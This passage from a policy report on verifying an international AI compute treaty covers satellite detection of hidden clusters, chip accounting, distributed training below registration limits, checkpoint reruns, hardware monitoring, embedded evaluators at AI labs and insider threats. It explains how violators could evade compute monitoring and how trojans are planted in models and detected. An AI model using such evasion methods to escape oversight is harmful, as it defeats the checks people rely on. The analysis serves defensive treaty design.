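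Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, so the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range, which corresponds to roughly 3,000 to 10,000 chips. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are undetectable, because a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test shows what is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest cluster that anyone could find.

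The result does not guarantee detection above 10 MW either, because nobody was trying to hide these data centres. A national search also has to deal with false alarms, which the success rate above 10 MW does not measure. If a program wrongly flagged one commercial building in a thousand, it would produce almost 6,000 false alarms in the United States alone, and someone would have to check each of them.

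Other researchers are more cautious about what satellites can do. The Federation of American Scientists limits its guidance to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch AI says it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Ten thousand chips therefore seems a reasonable estimate, but an optimistic one if the owner is trying to hide the cluster.

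A determined government can hide some of the signs, for example by generating its own electricity or making the site look like ordinary industry. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents under these conditions, and they describe the uncertainty as large. Putting a cluster under the sea would probably not make it easier to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) find in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a rich state could build one there, but that hiding one on land would be easier, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

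### Counting chips instead of buildings

Enforcers can estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster without finding it, by subtracting the chips they can account for from the number that manufacturers have made. Of 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unexplained, but they show no calculation for that figure.

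The largest hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing from the accounts, but that limit of a million is loose. If the figure is in H100-equivalents, as Epoch's totals usually are, a million chips could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 29 days. The real danger is probably smaller, because the missing chips presumably belong to many owners, including buyers of smuggled chips.

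Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's database of large data centres included 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. Those sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world's total, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch looked only for very large sites and relied on public sources. An inspectorate could require owners to supply addresses and then count the chips at each site.

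To match what satellites can do, inspectors would have to account for 99.95% of the 20.2 million, leaving about 10,000 unexplained. But even a less complete count has a great advantage over searching for buildings, because it works equally well whether the missing chips are in one place or a thousand.

### Comparing detection with the proposed limits

At the training speed assumed earlier, even a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could break one of the proposed bans within a year.

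| H100-equivalents | Largest run in one year | Proposed bans it would break | Detection if nobody hides the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | All four | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Al Ramiah, Scher | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Al Ramiah, Scher | Poor |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Scher | No distinctive sign |

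A ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP suits today's detection methods fairly well, because breaking it within a year takes about 79,000 chips. But 100 chips in a shipping container would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten months. Enforcers could not expect to find that container from the outside, so a ban as strict as Scher and colleagues' would have to depend on chip records and people who report violations.

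Satellites should be able to find clusters at Aguirre's limit of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they start to miss clusters at Miotti's limit of about 10,000. Clusters at Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 are more than 600 times smaller than Miotti's, too small for satellites to find.

A high limit doesn't stay enforceable for long if the compute needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling. If such a system needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, a cluster of 10,000 chips could train it within a year once the requirement had fallen about eightfold. The requirement would fall that far in just under two years at the slowest published rate of algorithmic progress and in about six months at the fastest.

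### Training spread over many small sites

So far the violator has needed to put all the chips in one building. Developers normally do this because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. Each group of chips works on a different batch of text, calculates how the model's weights should change, and combines its result with the other groups' results before the next step. Ordinary internet connections are thousands of times too slow for this exchange.

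Newer methods need much less communication. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for several steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them, and continue from the result. Google researchers developed an influential version called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks whether someone could use such methods to evade Scher and colleagues' treaty. Rahman, who works at MIRI, imagines a rich developer that keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, so that none has to register. Each site draws about as much power as 18 American homes. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for home internet, while the authorities search for them. MIRI's draft treaty tried to prevent this kind of arrangement.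 MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the treaty's drafters set the dividing line at a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second, 250 times what Rahman's sites need, because almost no home or ordinary business has a connection that fast.

The model starts with the raw amount of computation and reduces it for each source of waste:

equivalent compute = raw compute × η<sub>H</sub> × η<sub>comp</sub> × η<sub>rep</sub> × η<sub>act</sub>

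Each η is a number between 0 and 1. The first, η<sub>H</sub>, covers the loss from letting copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman sets it at 1 − α × log<sub>10</sub>(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. With 50 steps, the loss is about 9%. The loss from compression, covered by η<sub>comp</sub>, is only 1%. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different text. The factor for this, η<sub>rep</sub>, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. The last factor applies only when the model is too large for one site and several sites have to share each copy.

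The limited memory at each site adds a further penalty. The developer has to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient, so the model is worse than the amount of computation would suggest. The right-hand column of the table shows how much computation a well-planned training run in a single data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

| Compute after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good single-site run |
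|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distribution makes the hardware about three times as expensive, which would not deter a government or a large company. But at 10<sup>26</sup>, the developer would have to obtain and maintain about 75,000 chips at thousands of addresses, and would get a model that a single data centre could match with a fifth of the computation. Rahman thinks this measure of quality is somewhat too harsh, because developers often choose to train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

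The table doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's frontier models. Even the $3.8 billion project would match a single-site run of only 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while the largest runs of 2025 used more than 20 times as much. The evidence that projects can break a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by distributing their training is much stronger.

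The calculations also assume that the developer can train for up to 740 days. In a fast-moving field, a run that long would be pointless, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest worthwhile run:

T = 1 / (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed the rates to 6%, 50% and 3%, T would rise to two years. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore makes long, small-scale violations more attractive, although such violations would also give the authorities more time to detect them. Rahman says that even six-month runs could exceed the relevant limits.

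Nobody has tested anything close to the larger projects in the table. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, half the lowest amount in the table. Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to as many as 250 times more copies. Beyond the range of the data, Rahman generally assumes that performance gets worse, and Covenant-72B did better than an earlier version of Rahman's model predicted. On the other hand, Rahman assumes that good training text is plentiful and that all sites finish each round together.

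A looser limit on clusters would make it easier to distribute a run across sites, because efficiency falls much more slowly when the sites are larger. Under Aguirre's proposal, clusters of up to about 1,000 H100-equivalents need no licence. Eighty of them could do 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year if distribution wasted no computation. If it wasted half, 160 would be needed. The run would be illegal, but each cluster would appear legal. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each and suggest that a state would readily accept a 30% higher cost.

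### Rules for small clusters

Rahman recommends that clusters be registered if they exceed 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. Existing proposals count only computing power, but some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay within the treaty's limit and still have three times as much memory as 16 H100s. The extra memory lets it train a larger model and waste less computation. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips. This would not affect most research groups, since a standard eight-chip server has half that much.

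Under this rule, the largest model that fits at an unregistered site would shrink from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about 50% more, which is a modest obstacle for anyone already prepared to spend $31 million. The rule would not affect the $1.6 million project at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because 16 H100s have exactly the permitted amount of memory. It would mainly help by making larger projects employ more people and rent more premises, which gives the authorities more chances to hear about them.

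Slowing down internet connections would in theory be more effective. At 10 megabits per second, a distributed training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But governments would have to impose that speed on entire countries, and the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second. Monitoring internet traffic for signs of training isn't promising either, because nearly all traffic is encrypted and the amounts of data involved are no larger than a household's.

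Rahman has more confidence in a chip register with location checks, rating it highly effective against companies and criminals and moderately effective against states. Spreading the work across many sites wastes computation, so it takes more chips than a single cluster would, and a good register makes each extra chip harder to get. Large purchases also leave financial records. Whistleblowers could help too, since a network of hundreds of sites needs many more workers than one building.

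Finding one site would not necessarily end the project. Investigators might be unable to prove that 16 chips in a rented room were part of a larger project, and with the newest methods, training can continue when a site drops out. Rahman therefore advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, which requires the authorities to identify much of the network first.

### What intelligence agencies could add

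Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers with public data and small budgets. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept communications, recruit informants and follow payments. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that such agencies may be able to find clusters that open research would miss.

Combining sources can narrow a search far more than any one of them could alone. Suppose that satellite images leave 10,000 buildings that might contain a cluster. If electricity records eliminate 95% of them and purchase records eliminate 95% of the rest, only 25 remain. This works even if no single source can identify the right building, provided that the sources fail for different reasons. That condition is hardest to meet when the violator is a government, which can control the electricity company, the airspace and the local press at once.

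Intelligence agencies have found some secret nuclear sites and nearly missed others. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that they had been watching Iran build an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Syria came much closer to keeping its project secret, and had almost finished a reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. American officials later said that their analysts had seen the building in satellite images but couldn't establish its purpose until they obtained photographs from inside. An ordinary-looking building full of chips would be hard to identify for the same reason, and its owner could finish a training run in much less time than it takes to build a reactor.

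The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate is quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The group gives this range an 80% chance of being right, but says that its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, the range would be 20,000 to 280,000. Satellites should be able to find even the smaller amount if it were all in one undisguised cluster.

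An agency that suspects a hidden cluster also has to convince other governments, preferably without exposing its informants. The usual way to do this is to inspect the site at short notice. Rahman points to the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 a year. At that rate, inspectors could visit most of the candidate sites in the first year if intelligence had narrowed the search to 25 buildings, but they would need more than 50 years to visit 1,000. A search for clusters of 1,000 chips could plausibly leave that many candidates.

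## Checking what declared data centres and laboratories do

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they still have to find out what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues, divides this task into confirming three claims about a declared site: the company did the work it declared, that work followed the rules, and the chips did nothing else.

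### Following one training run

Suppose a country bans training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a company there has a declared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The company plans a legal run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which will occupy all the chips for about two weeks. The chips will run a chatbot for the rest of the month.

The company first declares what it will run. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it hands over its code, its data, the model's weights and a record of how hard the chips worked, preferably by a method that keeps them confidential. It also provides intermediate results, most usefully checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training so that they can resume after a crash. In this example the run has 1,000 stretches of about 20 minutes, with a checkpoint after each. The company could send inspectors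 a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint as soon as it saves the file. If anyone altered the file later, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

Meters record how much power the chips draw, and other devices record the data traffic between chips. Training tends to use a lot of power steadily, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with demand. Ansari reports that programs given such measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators in those tests were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested whether an operator could disguise a training run. Power monitoring could also mistake a climate simulation for training, and no published study gives its false-alarm rate.

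The meters are more useful for estimating how much work the chips did in total. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips can do 300,000 chip-days of work. In compute accounting, inspectors subtract the declared training run (about 145,000 chip-days), the chatbot and any idle time from this total, then check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run.

Inspectors also pick some of the 1,000 stretches at random and rerun them on a cluster that both sides trust. They load the checkpoint from the start of a stretch, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

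A mismatch in either the checkpoints or the totals leads to an inquiry. If the power readings imply 300,000 chip-days of work but the declarations account for only 270,000, the unexplained 30,000 would be enough for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The cause may be innocent, such as a faulty meter or crashed jobs that the company had to repeat, so inspectors would first ask for an explanation. If they didn't get a good one, they could investigate further, demand more intrusive checks at that site, or have the cluster paused.

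### Why rerunning exposes false records

A company might spend the two weeks training a forbidden model and invent the records of the legal run. Running the declared code from each invented checkpoint would then have to produce the next one. The obvious way to get such a series is to do the legal training, which would occupy the chips the company wanted for the forbidden model.

Inspectors can repeat a random sample of stretches instead of the whole run. If the company invented 100 of the 1,000 stretches, checking 23 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one invented stretch. Checking those 23 would take a trusted cluster of 100 chips about 33 days. If the company invented only ten, inspectors would have to check 206 for the same chance, but those ten would free only 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of computing, a two-hundredth of the limit.

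Rounding complicates the comparison. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A rerun on 100 chips divides the work differently from the original run on 10,000, so it adds numbers in a different order. Each small difference affects the next training step, and over many steps the two sets of weights diverge even if nobody cheated.

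Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, enough to avoid accusing honest companies but not so much that a cheat could hide a change within the margin. Rerunning shorter stretches would give the differences less time to grow. Inspectors could also require software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it would run somewhat slower. Checking a chatbot is harder still, because its output is partly random and the company would have to store its customers' conversations for the rerun.

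Rerunning also can't prove that the company used the code it declared. The company could declare a slow program that takes 14 days, secretly run a faster version that gives nearly the same result in 10, and use the other 4 days for something else. In 4 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast a skilled team could have done the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a rerun.

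How accurate these checks must be depends on the threshold. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents can do 36.5 million chip-days of work in a year. The table gives the share of that work a violator would need to hide.

| Ban on training runs above | Chip-days needed | Share of the data centre's yearly work |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 29 million | 79% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.9 million | 8% |
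| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 289,000 | 0.8% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 0.08% |

Fairly crude meters could enforce the highest of these limits at such a site, but with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an error of 0.1% would be enough to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for work that takes thousands of chips several months. Three thousand chips would do roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in three months, so Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is well below the scale these checks are meant for.

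### Checks inside the chip and around it

Inspectors can get this information from features built into the chips or from devices added later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the options into six layers, three of which rely on people.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Owners may tamper with chips, and buyers may distrust the maker | Partly in use, but years from being secure enough |
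| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Under two years for one related design, by a 2024 estimate |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total work, to compare with reruns | Small violations fit within the error | Basic meters now, tamper-proof systems later |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Nearly ready |
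| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the company doesn't control | Hard for other countries to confirm | In use |

Features built into the chips can reveal the most. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version, and that software can then keep signed records of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted material, so inspectors can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would keep secrets safe from every state, and a government breaking a treaty could have its engineers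 take apart the chips in its own buildings.

A chip could also count its own operations. H100s already have such counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A stronger proposal is to add 10,000 tiny circuits to each chip, which would take up less than 1% of its area. These would count down a permitted amount of computation and block the chip if it had no valid licence.

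Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 in that time. A meter that engineers start designing today for a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP might have to enforce one near 10<sup>24</sup> by the time it was widespread.

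Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner because they might work with existing hardware. In one design, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if someone breaks in. The processor can save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed this kind of device among ideas without a working prototype.

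Expert estimates of what it would take to build hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Nobody has yet tested such a system against a determined government, so basing a treaty on the lower estimate would be unwise.

Baker and colleagues hope to compensate for weak layers by combining several. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch 87.5% of violations. As in the search for hidden clusters, combining layers works less well against a government, because it can pressure staff who might report violations and it controls the building where the meters are.

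### Inspectors, slow cables and the power switch

Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could immediately send inspectors to count chips and install cameras. The cameras would help show that no chips had been removed, but not what the remaining chips were running.

Limiting the connections between chips would restrict what the chips could run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Ordinary training across several groups would then be too slow, but the data centre could still run a chatbot, which has to send only text. At four bytes per token, 100,000 tokens a second need only about 3 megabits per second. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

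The limit would have to be very tight, because Rahman's calculations suggest that distributed training can work over a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second. It also wouldn't stop a single group of chips from training a model by itself, and a group of 128 would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven and a half months. Slow cables therefore seem promising for enforcing a high threshold but inadequate for the strictest proposals.

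If inspectors can't confirm what a cluster is doing, they can have it switched off, which is the fallback Koopmanschap and Barten rely on. This requires no new technology. Inspectors would disconnect the power, seal the equipment, and leave cameras and a meter to show that nobody had reconnected it. They would also have to keep counting the chips, because an idle chip is easier to remove unnoticed.

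Switching off a cluster also stops its legitimate work. If an H100-equivalent earns $2 an hour, shutting down 100,000 of them loses $4.8 million a day in revenue, and hospitals or businesses may depend on the models running on them. Governments would be reluctant to keep every site shut down until better checks were ready, which could take years. A state could also expel the inspectors and turn the power back on, though other governments would know that it had done so.

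### What inspectors could learn

To confirm that a training run was legal, inspectors may need to see the code, data and weights that a company most wants to protect. A military laboratory would have even more to keep secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information.

One solution is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A company would send in its files, and inspectors would run the tests there. Very little information would leave the building. If each test gave only a pass or a fail, it would release a single bit, whereas the weights of a one-terabyte model contain eight trillion bits, so nobody could extract the model through test results. The parties would still have to agree on whose chips to use and satisfy themselves that the maker had left no hidden way in.

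Encryption helps less when inspectors walk around the site. They can see how engineers have arranged and cooled the machines, learn who works there, and perhaps plant a device. Excluding them would make cheating easier, so a treaty would have to accept some of this risk. The inspectors would become insiders, some with access to several rival laboratories.

An inspectorate would also attract thieves. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, receives confidential material from several developers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. An inspectorate that held material from every frontier developer would be a much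 more valuable target.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

California and New York already require frontier developers to plan for risks from models that only their own staff use, and to report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). But the companies write both the plans and the reports, and neither state's law sets a minimum standard for the plans.

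The nearest thing to resident inspectors is a voluntary arrangement that began in October 2026. It had a forerunner early that year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

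Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving such access. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions.

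METR has already published one partial disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic provided extensive confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

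OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16, is more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's assignment is the closest to checking a training run. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will use saved checkpoints and monitoring records to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run.

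Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. They must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

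Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

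Some of these restrictions would be normal under a treaty. A state can refuse a particular nuclear inspector, for example, and inspectors keep commercial secrets. But a treaty would oblige the company to admit inspectors, who would report to an authority that could act on their findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has over it, and points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors act for a government with legal power over the bank.

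The evaluators also lack an agreed standard to check against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. A limit on training compute is easier to check in this respect, because inspectors can compare the number of FLOP used with the limit.

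But nobody has asked OpenAI's four assessors to make that comparison. Their assignments cover how models behave and how well the company tests and monitors them, not whether its chips have done undeclared work. To check for undeclared work, an inspectorate would need a count of the chips, its own meters and the right to rerun samples of the work at every large data centre in each country that signed the treaty.

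## What one insider could do

Counting chips and metering data centres can catch people who use a lot of computing power, but an employee who copies a finished model uses almost none. The regime loses control of the model even though all the chips and computing use are still accounted for. Other kinds of insider harm are easier to contain or repair than a copied model.

Delaney and colleagues describe three kinds of harm that a rogue employee could do with a company's internal models: sabotaging the company's research, using a model to cause a catastrophe, and copying the weights. A control regime also has to guard against employees who pass on research methods or falsify the records that inspectors rely on.

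| What the insider does | What the regime loses | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights | Control over who runs the model | Almost never, once a copy has left the building |
| Passes on research methods | Part of the safety margin in its compute threshold | No, but the recipient still needs chips and time |
| Falsifies records or hides a run | Knowledge of what the chips did | Often, if inspectors find out before a copy of the new model leaves |
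| Spoils a training run | Little, though the laboratory loses time and computing | Usually, by going back to a saved copy |
| Secretly alters a model | Confidence in its tests of that model | Only if someone knows which saved copy is clean |

### Harms that leave the weights in place

An insider who leaks research methods lets an outsider train the same model on fewer chips. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, or 2,890 H100-equivalents for 100 days. If the leaked method cuts the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer did, the outsider needs only about 400 chips. Searchers might notice the larger cluster from outside, but they would probably miss the smaller one. The leak can't be undone, but regulators can lower the regime's threshold to compensate if they learn of it.

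One employee will rarely know anything that valuable. Much of the progress in training comes from small improvements by many people, and written instructions can be hard to follow without help from someone who has done the work. The outsider also has to get the chips and run them for months, so the chip register and the search for hidden clusters could still reveal the project.

Hiding a training run is harder for one person, because many colleagues would notice if 10,000 chips were busy for a month on something nobody had mentioned. A small run at a large site is easier to hide. At a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP uses only 0.8% of the computing the site does in a year, and the person who keeps the site's records, or an inspector who reads the meters, might be able to cover up that much. If other inspectors discover the deception in time, they can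 have the new model deleted and correct the accounts, but they would also have to recheck everything else that person had signed.

An insider could simply spoil a training run, and the laboratory would lose any work done since the last good checkpoint. Secretly altering a model is more serious. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme to find hidden behaviour in AI models, started by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Someone plants the behaviour during training, for example by tampering with the data, and it stays dormant in normal tests until a particular trigger appears. A regime that licenses models based on their test results could therefore approve a model that an insider had altered to pass.

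The programme's researchers developed two main ways to find such alterations. One is to look for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works best on small models. The other is to work backwards to find the trigger, which is more powerful but takes much more computing. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods fail on large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

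Engineers don't know how to remove an alteration with certainty, even after finding it. The safest remedy is to retrain from a copy saved before the tampering, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and requires knowing when the tampering happened. By the time they find the alteration, the altered model may have helped to produce training data for its successor, and Delaney and colleagues warn that the damage could compound from one model to the next.

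An insider can also misuse a model without stealing it. Laboratories keep versions without the usual safety restrictions, and their staff have the newest models before anyone else. People at Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Withdrawing an insider's access doesn't undo an attack they have already prepared with the model's help.

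### Why copied weights matter most

Training a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, or 289 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can usually find a site that large.

Memory is the main limit on running the finished model. If the model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, its weights take up one terabyte. They fit on two servers with eight H100s each, leaving about 280 gigabytes for the text that the model is working on. Those 16 chips are the most that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow outside declared facilities. Training the model on them would take about 5,000 years.

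This comparison depends on the size of the model, which the leading companies don't publish. A model with three trillion parameters would need five servers, well above the treaty's limit. The comparison also assumes one byte per parameter. Developers often use two in training, but they can usually compress a finished model to one with little loss of quality. The thief would need the code that describes how the network fits together as well. On the other hand, a thief with newer chips would need fewer of them. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a single eight-chip server could just hold the trillion-parameter model. Even if the estimate of 16 chips is too low by a factor of ten, 160 is still far too few for satellites to find.

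Without the stolen weights, someone with 16 chips would have to wait for better training methods. At the published rates of algorithmic progress, it would be between 3 and 10 years before those chips could train a model to a capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today. Stealing the weights removes that wait and gives the thief the original model, whereas distillation produces an imitation that is usually weaker. The thief can then train away the model's safety restrictions with very little computing.

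Nobody can reliably get the weights back either. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within about two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people had already downloaded the model and begun building on it. LLaMA wasn't the kind of dangerous model a ban would target, but such a model would spread just as easily. Police who recover a stolen drive also can't tell whether it held the only copy.

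### What the thief would still lack

One reply is that someone who steals a model gets only part of what makes a frontier laboratory powerful. The laboratory also has enough chips to run the model for millions of people, staff who know how to improve it, and a better model in development.

The shortage of chips limits what the thief could do. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> for a model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token. If 16 H100s achieve a tenth of their top speed, they produce about 800 tokens a second, enough for 20 AI agents each writing 40 tokens a second. A hundred thousand such agents would need about 80,000 chips, and enforcers would have a good chance of finding those. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token would produce more tokens on the same hardware, but the operation would still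 be small.

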